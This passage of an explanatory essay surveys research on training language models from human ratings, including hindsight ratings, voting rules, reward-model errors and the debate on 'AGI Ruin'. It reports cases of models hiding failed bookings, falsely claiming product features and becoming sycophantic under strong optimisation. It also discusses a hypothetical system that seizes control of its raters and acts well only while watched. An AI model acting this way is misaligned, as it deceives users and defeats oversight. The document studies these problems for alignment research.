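This fits the true values, s = 1 and f = −2, but it also fits s = 0.7 and f = 0.7, which would make a hidden failure as good as a success. More ratings of the same message wouldn't show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues found that even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe can only sometimes recover the values from ratings, apart from a constant added to all of them.

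The developer could learn more by showing some users the hotel's own record of a successful booking. These users would be certain of the result and rate it 1, so s = 1, and the equation then gives f = −2. The developer can see which bookings failed and can use this value in training to penalise the assistant for hiding failures.

The calculation is very sensitive to errors about what raters believe. If the developer thinks users are 95% sure instead of 90%, the calculation gives f = −5. If the developer thinks they are 70% sure, it gives f = 0, and hiding a failure looks no worse than admitting it. Users also differ in how much they trust an assistant, and their trust changes with experience. When the developer has a record of what the assistant did, showing it to raters would be simpler than modelling their beliefs. Modelling would be more useful when the record is too long or technical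 for raters to follow, but their beliefs are then also harder to estimate.

### Rating after the consequences

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. A user who rated the hotel assistant after arriving would give 1 for a successful booking and −2 for a false one. The dishonest assistant would average −0.5 and the honest one 0.5, so the ratings would match the true values.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and lets bad advice harm people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the consequences instead. In their main test, a shop's chatbot could see a table of three products' features, while customers had to ask about them. A language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. In ordinary training, it judged them right after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs.

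With immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied during training while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when none did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true value rose.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. The true value in the table is −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest.

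| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

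Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulated consequences are partly wrong. As long as the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. A wrong simulation could still teach it to recommend the wrong product.

The shop is an easy case because the correct features are known and each customer makes one decision. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Raters may never discover some mistakes. A person who wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 may give an answer with that date the same rating a month later, and a simulation that used the same date would confirm the mistake.

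Hindsight also works better for things people did than for things they were talked out of. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so their later ratings couldn't show whether the chatbot had put them off a good purchase. Users of the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would eventually discover a false booking, but someone it had talked out of a trip might never learn why it had done so. Advice about personal conflicts is even harder to judge in hindsight, because someone who has come to believe they were in the right may still approve of the advice after losing a friend.

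### Models that shape their own comparisons

Training can strengthen a bad habit even when raters always pick the better answer, because the model being trained usually writes the answers they compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, chose the better answers, so when only one of two answers contained the word, it usually chose that one. Training on these choices raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to about 100%.

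When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, so it had no preference for the word itself. Human raters in a survey showed much the same pattern of choices. Choosing the best of several answers also strengthened other habits that the researchers had tied to quality, including promoting brands, making sexist claims and expressing a wish for self-preservation.

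Knowing what the raters believed wouldn't correct this, because they weren't mistaken about which answer was better. Comparing answers of similar quality, only some of which have the habit, would help more. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and quality and fitted a new reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers no longer made the word more common. But a developer has to suspect a particular habit before arranging such comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model eventually suppressed the word, but the answers also improved more slowly. The researchers had built the link into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

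## When raters disagree

In the Suez example, the 60% of raters who preferred answer A were wrong. But raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose someone asks for feedback on a short story, and answer A is blunt while answer B is gentle. On a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal), 60% of raters value A at 1.0 and the other 40% value it at 0, while all of them value B at 0.9. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40. But A's average value is 0.60 (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0), while B's is 0.90.

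These are the same comparisons as in the Suez example, so a reward model fitted to them gives A the same lead of 0.405. The developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the raters are mistaken or just disagree. If the 60% are mistaken, the developer needs better-informed raters. If they just like bluntness, better-informed raters would choose the same way, and the developer has to decide how to weigh the majority's mild preference against the strong preference of the other 40%.

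One way to decide is to average the values, which assumes that they can be compared between people. Suppose the minority's values were really a tenth as large, at 0 for A and 0.09 for B. B's average would then fall to 0.58, just below A's. The minority would still choose B every time, so we can't tell from their choices which scale is right.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity and income, the instructions they followed and their lapses of judgement, so the theory covers both disagreement and error. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such ratings ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

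An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. The answer most people prefer has the higher count when there are only two, but it can lose when there are three or more. Suppose the comparisons also include a rambling answer, C, which the majority value at 0 and the minority at 0.1.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
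| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.90 |
| C (rambling) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0.04 |

B now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. If raters compare each pair equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

This happens because a single score has to account for all of an answer's comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answers with the highest average actual win rates get the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can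 give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. That helped in the table, where nobody disliked B, but it does harm in an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025). A third of readers value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, but their average value is 1, compared with 1.33 for both long and short ones.

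A minority with a lot at stake can also lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the students who need the money. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

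Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count and average value rank answers the same way if the differences between raters are independent from answer to answer and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. The two rankings can differ when some answers, such as A, divide people much more than others.

### Small changes that alter the winner

The result also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. Suppose they add three reworded versions of B, and raters are indifferent between all four versions. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, but B's Borda count falls to 58%, the average of 40% against A, 50% against each of the three rewordings and 100% against C. A now ranks first, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

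Language models produce many near-duplicates like these. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Developers must choose how to measure similarity, and the scores depend on that choice.

The ranking of answers also depends on how developers process the ratings. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. In the example with three answers, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first, but B comes first if the developers keep every individual verdict.

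Raters can exploit the Borda count by lying. If more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 60% and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Sometimes no ranking can match the majority's choices. Suppose one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and Yu (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that no single score can be consistent with such a cycle. They add that a reward model's internal representation determines which answers it can tell apart, and therefore which of the conflicting comparisons it can register.

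Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model which scores answers by adding up weighted features can misrank two answers even when every rater agrees on which is better. The model uses the same weights for all comparisons, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may get this pair wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

### How much average value can be lost

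Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a training method can do. For any group of people, they divide the highest average value a policy could achieve by the average value the method delivers. In the first example, a method that always gives A has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. The method's distortion is its largest ratio across all possible groups.

They assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

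P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−k × (value of A − value of B))]

The values are between 0 and 1, and a larger k means raters choose more consistently. With k = 4.6, a rater comparing a perfect answer with a worthless one makes the wrong choice 1% of the time.

Some inconsistency in raters' choices helps, because the choices of people with weak preferences partly cancel out. With k = 4.6, the 60% who slightly prefer A would choose it only 61% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B would choose B 98% of the time. B would then win 63% of all comparisons, and the majority verdict would match the average values. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, the comparisons would not show how strongly anyone felt.

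However, this help is limited. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) ÷ (1 − e^−k)

With k = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so even the best method may deliver only 43% of the achievable average value. For example, suppose 2.3% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost evenly. The first answer is worth more than twice as much on average as any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

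Ordinary reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is above this minimum and at most the minimum squared, which is about 5.5 when k = 4.6. With a limit, distortion can grow exponentially with k. The proof of exponential growth uses comparisons mostly of answers the starting policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether distortion would be as bad if raters compared the policy's typical answers.

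They also apply the theory to Arena's chatbot leaderboard, which fits the same kind of model to visitors' votes. The top-ranked chatbot may not be the most valuable to users on average, and the ranking may depend on which chatbots Arena pairs most often.

These are all worst cases. For a more realistic example, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as competing answers and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each. The Borda count put the third reply first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth reply, "not at all likely", had the highest average value. Moderately changing how often each reply appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. But the values came from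 a model of how people choose, and the researchers selected the question, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

### Collecting more from each rater

If comparisons between two answers split 50–50, either the raters are indifferent or half of them strongly prefer each answer. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Asking each person twice could, because indifferent people would change their choice more often than people with a strong preference.

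Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. A developer could then optimise for average value or some other goal. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking raters to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) can be approximately corrected if each comparison in the data is paired with a second one by the same rater. Developers would have to keep track of which ratings came from the same person.

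Unlike comparisons, scores record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a regression fitted to people's values recovers the average, so it would correctly put B at 0.90 and A at 0.60. But real scores can be unstable, and one person's 4 out of 5 may mean the same as another person's 3.

None of this distinguishes disagreement from error. Someone who is wrongly convinced that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 will choose that date twice, without hesitating, and give it a high score.

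### Who the raters are

Who supplies the ratings can matter as much as how developers combine them. The InstructGPT ratings came from only about 40 contractors. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with the views of 60 US demographic groups. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. Those models are now old, and the study couldn't separate the raters' effect from that of the rest of the training.

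Later projects recruited more widely. PRISM, published in 2024, collected scores from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A model's rank depended partly on where the participants lived. Community Alignment surveyed 15,000 people in five countries in 2025 and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers raters see reflect similar values, even a diverse group can't express a preference for something different.

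Representative samples would stop a few dozen contractors from standing in for everyone, but they wouldn't change how a reward model combines raters' choices. In the example with two answers, a perfectly representative sample would still favour A by 60 to 40. With Pell Grants, a representative sample of students would correct for the company's richer customers, but students who need the grants could still be a minority. And on a factual question, people in a representative sample can share a common mistake.

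### Predicting a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model estimates an average and a variance for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(average of A − average of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A large variance suggests that something the model can't see affects how people rate the answer.

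The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons. For half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward models weren't told which instructions applied. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to check how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The model in the last two rows estimates the probability of each of several possible values.

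| Reward model | Ratings used | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, with a penalty for spread | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Penalising answers with a wide spread more than halved the harmful choices and did not reduce helpfulness any further. The version with an average and a variance improved less. Its harmful choices fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points.

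The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles people with different values. Penalising spread in ratings makes a chatbot avoid answers that divide people, which could include a correct answer to a politically sensitive question. Without the penalty, the developer knows that an answer is divisive but still has to decide what to do about it.

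### Explicit voting rules

Developers could also choose a voting rule deliberately instead of getting the Borda count by default. Researchers have studied one called maximal lotteries, which picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat on average. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it. In the cycle of A, B and C, it picks each a third of the time.

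Nash learning from human feedback applies this rule to language models. It trains a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy, without reducing the comparisons to a single score for each answer. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest possible distortion (2.34 when k = 4.6), regardless of how developers choose the pairs to compare or how far they let the policy move from the starting model.

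Nash learning has the better guarantee, but an ordinary reward model can still produce a better result. In the example with three answers, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so Nash learning would always give A, with an average value of 0.60. An ordinary reward model would favour B, with an average value of 0.90. The raters in that example are perfectly consistent, and Nash learning's guarantee weakens without limit as raters approach perfect consistency.

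When majority preferences form a cycle, Nash learning chooses among the answers at random, so people who ask the same question can get different ones. That may be acceptable for story feedback, but it is harder to defend for advice with serious consequences. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-duplicate answers can still change the result, though adding exact copies can't.

A voting rule doesn't remove the need to choose a goal either. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, a rule that multiplies people's values, ranks the first answer higher because its value is spread more equally. All of these rules also rely on people's existing preferences, which deliberation might change.

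### Models for groups and individuals

If a developer knows who prefers which answer, the model can give different people different answers. Giving A to the 60% and B to the 40% would have an average value of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than giving either answer to everyone.

Shirali and colleagues point out that separate models are expensive to train and store. Each model also has fewer ratings to learn from. People belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very few raters. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids dividing raters by combination by keeping one mix of answers for each group. A user gets a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups, and each comparison updates the mixes for all the groups that include the rater.

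The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as true values and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. The six groups were everyone and five subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they compared, as a ratio, the value the method delivered and the value of the best single mix of coffees for that group. A ratio of 1 means the method matched the best mix.

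| Method | Ratio for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' group method | 1.08 |
| Coffees served at random | 1.12 |
| Group method, treating everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Both methods that treated everyone alike raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group was more satisfied with random coffee than with either method.

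The method requires the developer to choose the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues chose their groups after seeing the coffee data, and they call the study exploratory. They also had only four coffees to choose from, whereas a chatbot can write almost any answer.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The ratio for the worst-served group was 1.07 with the group method and 1.36 with Nash learning. Two of the six answers were false, but they were rarely the favourites, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a group that preferred a false answer. In theory, when nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the limits on the policy allow it, the group method almost always gives them that answer.

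For the story feedback, that is what the developer wants. With the Suez ratings, it would give the correct date to the 40% who already preferred it and the wrong one to the other 60%. Everyone would get the answer they liked, and average ratings would rise. A model fitted to one person's ratings could learn to flatter that person in the same way, and satisfied users would have little reason to complain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed with users more when shown a profile of them, which gives some reason for concern. But the profiles were in the prompt, so the test didn't measure the effect of training on one person's ratings.

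Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer could personalise the tone and length of answers but keep a common standard for accuracy. The developer would still need separate evidence about accuracy, because the ratings don't show which disagreements are about taste rather than accuracy.

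Some disagreements come from how raters interpret the question, rather than from taste or fact. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each might rate very consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer who built a separate model for each of these raters would be mistaking a vague question for a difference in values, and could ask a clearer question instead.

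## Can ratings define a good answer?

If developers can't tell from ratings which disagreements are about taste and which are about accuracy, they need another standard. A defender of ratings can reply that nobody is better placed to supply it than the people asking the questions.

### The case for ratings

A user who wants a bedtime story for a nervous child, or a plainer explanation of her mortgage, knows what she needs. If she finds the explanation clear, an expert can't tell her it isn't, because it was meant to be clear to her. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, gives ratings this role. Developers train on correct answers where they exist, as in mathematics, and use preferences for questions such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

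Overruling users also requires some authority, such as the company rules that paid raters apply or the professional standards that experts apply. Han and colleagues made a partly similar argument when they trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions. A company that overrules its users for their own good may also be protecting its reputation, and users can't easily tell which motive is behind a decision. Ratings from millions of people at least prevent a small group of employees from deciding alone what everyone should read.

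This argument is good for aims but poor for facts, since people usually ask factual questions when they don't know the answer. Ratings don't remove the company's authority either, because Meta decided to count hearts and how much weight to give them.

### The argument from systematic error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that ratings would be a disastrous goal for a very capable system. He sets out his reasons in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of ways in which he expects such systems to kill everyone. His argument has three premises:

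- Human raters make systematic errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
- The model that best predicts their ratings also predicts these errors.
- A system that maximises the predicted rating will seek out the cases where an error raises it.

He concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them.

Eli Tyre found this hard to follow and asked John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, to explain it. They published the exchange as *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre accepted that ratings are biased, but asked why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are nearly right. In his view, ratings are wildly wrong in many situations.

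The first premise is well supported, since raters favour long, confident and agreeable answers. A commenter on the dialogue gives another example. When asked how much we should be willing to spend to save one child with leukaemia, most people say there is no limit, because any other answer sounds heartless. This error is easy to describe and predict. A hospital that followed the answer literally could spend its whole budget on one patient.

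Wentworth's stronger claim has less evidence. He points out that people report different levels of happiness with an activity depending on whether they are asked before, during or after it. He might spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but they make up only about 30% of his memory of the day. This doesn't show how wrong people are about chatbot answers, where the measured biases range from slight to severe.

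### Whether models learn the errors

One objection to the second premise is that neural networks can learn well from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy on new digits was still above 90%.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Out of 101 labels for pictures of a seven, one is deliberately correct and the other 100 are random, so about ten of those are also correct. "Seven" gets about 11 labels, while each of the other nine digits gets about 10. Roughly 89% of the labels are wrong, but the correct one is still the most common. The researchers also tried errors that favoured easily confused categories, but still kept the correct label more common than any wrong one.

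Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general result of this kind. If there are K possible labels, a suitable network with enough data becomes as accurate as possible, provided the share of wrong labels is below

(K − 1) ÷ K

This is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between two answers. The proof covers only symmetric noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely and mistakes don't depend on the example.

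Raters' mistakes depend on the question. Suppose everyone chooses correctly on 95 questions out of 100, but 60% of raters choose the wrong answer on the other five, which involve popular misconceptions. Only 3% of comparisons are wrong, far below the 50% limit, but a reward model that fits the comparisons well will still give the wrong answer a higher score on all five questions.

Experiments on reward models show a similar tolerance for random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its score without added noise. It scored 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532, about the level of guessing, with all of them random. If a random label favours the better answer half the time, about three quarters of the labels still favour the better answer when half have been replaced.

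*Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that a systematic shift in the labels did little harm. The paper describes the shift as a calibration error, meaning an error in how raters use the scale. A rater who overstates every preference still prefers the same answers. Most of the Suez raters prefer the wrong answer, so the finding doesn't seem to count against Yudkowsky.

A better objection is that a capable model may know more than its raters. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. GPT-4 usually became more accurate than the weaker model, which suggests it partly used what it had learned in pre-training instead of copying every mistake.

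*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that students in this kind of experiment avoid some of their teacher's errors but tend to keep others, such as sycophancy. Agreeing with the user is a simple rule that accounts for many ratings, so learning it greatly reduces the loss. The paper proposes giving the model a description of the actual evaluator during training, then a description of an ideal one when people use the model. Developers would need to know the evaluator's faults well enough to describe them, and would have to decide what an ideal evaluator is like.

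Reward models also make errors that their raters don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers designed to isolate superficial features, and their choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. These extra errors give the policy more to exploit than it would have with the perfect predictors in Yudkowsky's argument.

### What strong optimisation does to errors

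Wentworth agrees with Tyre that a reward model can be slightly wrong without causing a disaster, but he adds that the approximation has to be accurate everywhere.

The mathematics supports him. Suppose the predicted value of every possible answer is within e of its true value, and the system chooses the answer with the highest prediction. The best answer's prediction is at most e below its true value, and the chosen answer's prediction is at least as high. The chosen answer's true value is at most e below its own prediction, so it is at most 2e below the best answer's true value, however many answers the system considers.

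A reward model can have a low average error and still lead a search to a bad answer. Suppose a model scores a million answers on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives 100 to one worthless answer that should score 0, and it scores all the others correctly, with none above 90. Its average error is only 0.0001 points, but a thorough search for the highest score will choose the worthless answer.

Both men allow exceptions. Wentworth says that larger errors can be harmless among answers that score very low under both the reward model and the true standard. Tyre says that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but that errors in ordinary situations can do damage. For example, when he was 20 he tried to read as many pages a day as possible, and soon found himself choosing lighter books.

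Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the effect of optimisation on a bad habit. For agreement with a user's false belief, let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. The best policy under a KL penalty changes this share by

p × (1 − p) × (M for agreeing answers − M for correcting answers) ÷ Z

where M is the average of exp(score/β) over the starting policy's answers of each kind, and Z is the average over all its answers. The habit becomes more common whenever M is higher for agreeing answers, which can happen even if their average score is lower.

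Suppose 10% of answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Answers that correct the user all score 1. One in ten of the agreeing answers is unusually persuasive and scores 4, while the others score 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.4.

| β | M for agreeing answers | M for correcting answers | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 21% |
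| 0.5 | 299 | 7.4 | 82% |

Gentle optimisation against the reward model makes the chatbot slightly less sycophantic, because answers that correct the user score higher on average. But stronger optimisation makes the chatbot much more sycophantic, because this selects for the few persuasive answers that the reward model overrates. A developer who tested only the gently optimised chatbot would think the reward model was helping.

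The formula also shows that a well-informed starting model can limit the damage. If the model agreed with the false belief only once in a thousand answers, training would raise the rate to 0.2% with β = 1 and 4% with β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. In their computational experiments, such biases in the reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

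They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy more common. The penalty applies to agreement with false beliefs, so someone still has to decide which user beliefs are false.

Harder optimisation can still lead to better answers. Another commenter on the dialogue reports a proof that selecting ever higher ratings also finds ever better answers. The proof assumes that each rating equals the true value plus an independent error, and that extreme true values are more likely than extreme errors. A third commenter objects that independence is unrealistic because the size of an error depends on the answer. In the sycophancy example, only the persuasive wrong answers have inflated scores.

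### From bad answers to disaster

These premises explain why training on ratings can make answers worse, but not why anyone would die. Wentworth points out that item 20 is a conditional claim about what a system would do if it optimised hard for human ratings. It leaves open whether training produces such a system.

Tyre doubts that it would, because training also rewards much that is good. If people reward kindness and honesty along with flattery, the system should come to value kindness and honesty to some extent. He thinks this would give it a reason to reject ruthless plans, such as taking over the world to control its own ratings.

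Wentworth replies that training favours the higher-rated answer even when it isn't the better one. Suppose the higher-rated answer is also the better one in 970 of 1,000 training cases. A system aiming for good answers gets the higher rating 970 times, while one aiming for high ratings gets it 1,000 times. Training therefore pushes the system towards aiming for high ratings. How completely it stops aiming for good answers depends on how it learns, which can't be worked out from these numbers.

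He then imagines a powerful system that has learned to pursue ratings. It might lock the raters into suits that make them press thumbs-up, or take over the software and fill the database with approvals. Tyre objects that raters would punish such behaviour severely if it appeared in a simulation during training. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its training would avoid mistreating simulated raters while real raters were watching, but could control the real raters once it was outside the simulation.

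This leads Tyre to a difficulty in training a safe system this way. The system has to generalise from separate lessons against stabbing and shooting people to a broader rule against harming them, but not so far that it explains every lesson by what the raters approved of. Tyre is tentatively persuaded, though he expects real systems to develop in ways that neither he nor Wentworth has predicted. Wentworth also mentions a more hopeful possibility, which he associates with the researcher Alex Turner, that a system's habits and planning might happen to settle on the intended goal.

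For present chatbots, the argument supports the more limited conclusion that training on ratings can spread misconceptions, flattery and bad advice. Developers can correct the failures they notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. They are less likely to notice a falsehood that they and the raters both believe.

The claim about far more capable systems needs three more assumptions: that the system understands how people produce its ratings, that it pursues high ratings as a goal, and that it can take control of the process. Experiments on how raters judge chatbot answers can't show whether these are true. Yudkowsky gives a reason why greater ability might not correct a system's goals. A system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, so it can correct those beliefs, but it gets no similar correction when its goals fit its training and differ from what people want.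 This is a reason to avoid making ratings the only goal of a very capable system, even for someone who finds the rest of his argument too speculative.

### Approval, preference and welfare

We can't say that raters are wrong about what they want without an account of what they really want. Suppose a man with ordinary back pain asks a chatbot how long to stay in bed, and it recommends two weeks in a kind tone.

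He gives the answer a thumbs-up, which shows approval. If he had seen a two-line answer with the same advice, he might have chosen it instead, so his approval doesn't establish a preference. His informed preference is for an answer telling him to keep moving, which he would want if he knew that long bed rest usually slows recovery. But even with all the facts, he might choose to help his daughter move house and accept another week of pain. His informed preference would then differ from his welfare, at least if welfare means his own health and comfort.

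The economist John Harsanyi drew a related distinction between manifest and true preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs or careless thinking. A thumbs-up records a manifest preference at best. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi counted only true preferences towards social welfare, and he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

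Full information creates a problem for question-answering, because a man who knew everything about back pain would have no use for an answer about it. The philosopher Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed person to want. The informed man doesn't need to be told to keep moving, but he would want his uninformed self to be told.

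Neither account describes something developers can collect. They can tell raters more, but they have to choose what to tell them. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that ratings also depend on what raters believe the system can do, and ask which beliefs would be best for raters to hold. A rater who thinks a chatbot can't check dates might prefer a cautious answer about the canal, while one who thinks it can might find the same caution annoying.

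Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences, even good ones, leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We already judge professionals by the standards of their role, so a pharmacist who pleases every customer may still be bad at the job.

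This approach suits question-answering well, because a reference librarian's standards would include getting dates right whether or not the reader liked the answer. But someone still needs the authority to set the rules for answers, even if not to judge each one. The people affected may not agree on the standards, and someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiations and what happens if they fail.

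### Written principles

A company can write such rules down and train a model to follow them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one method. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and these choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. In that study, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

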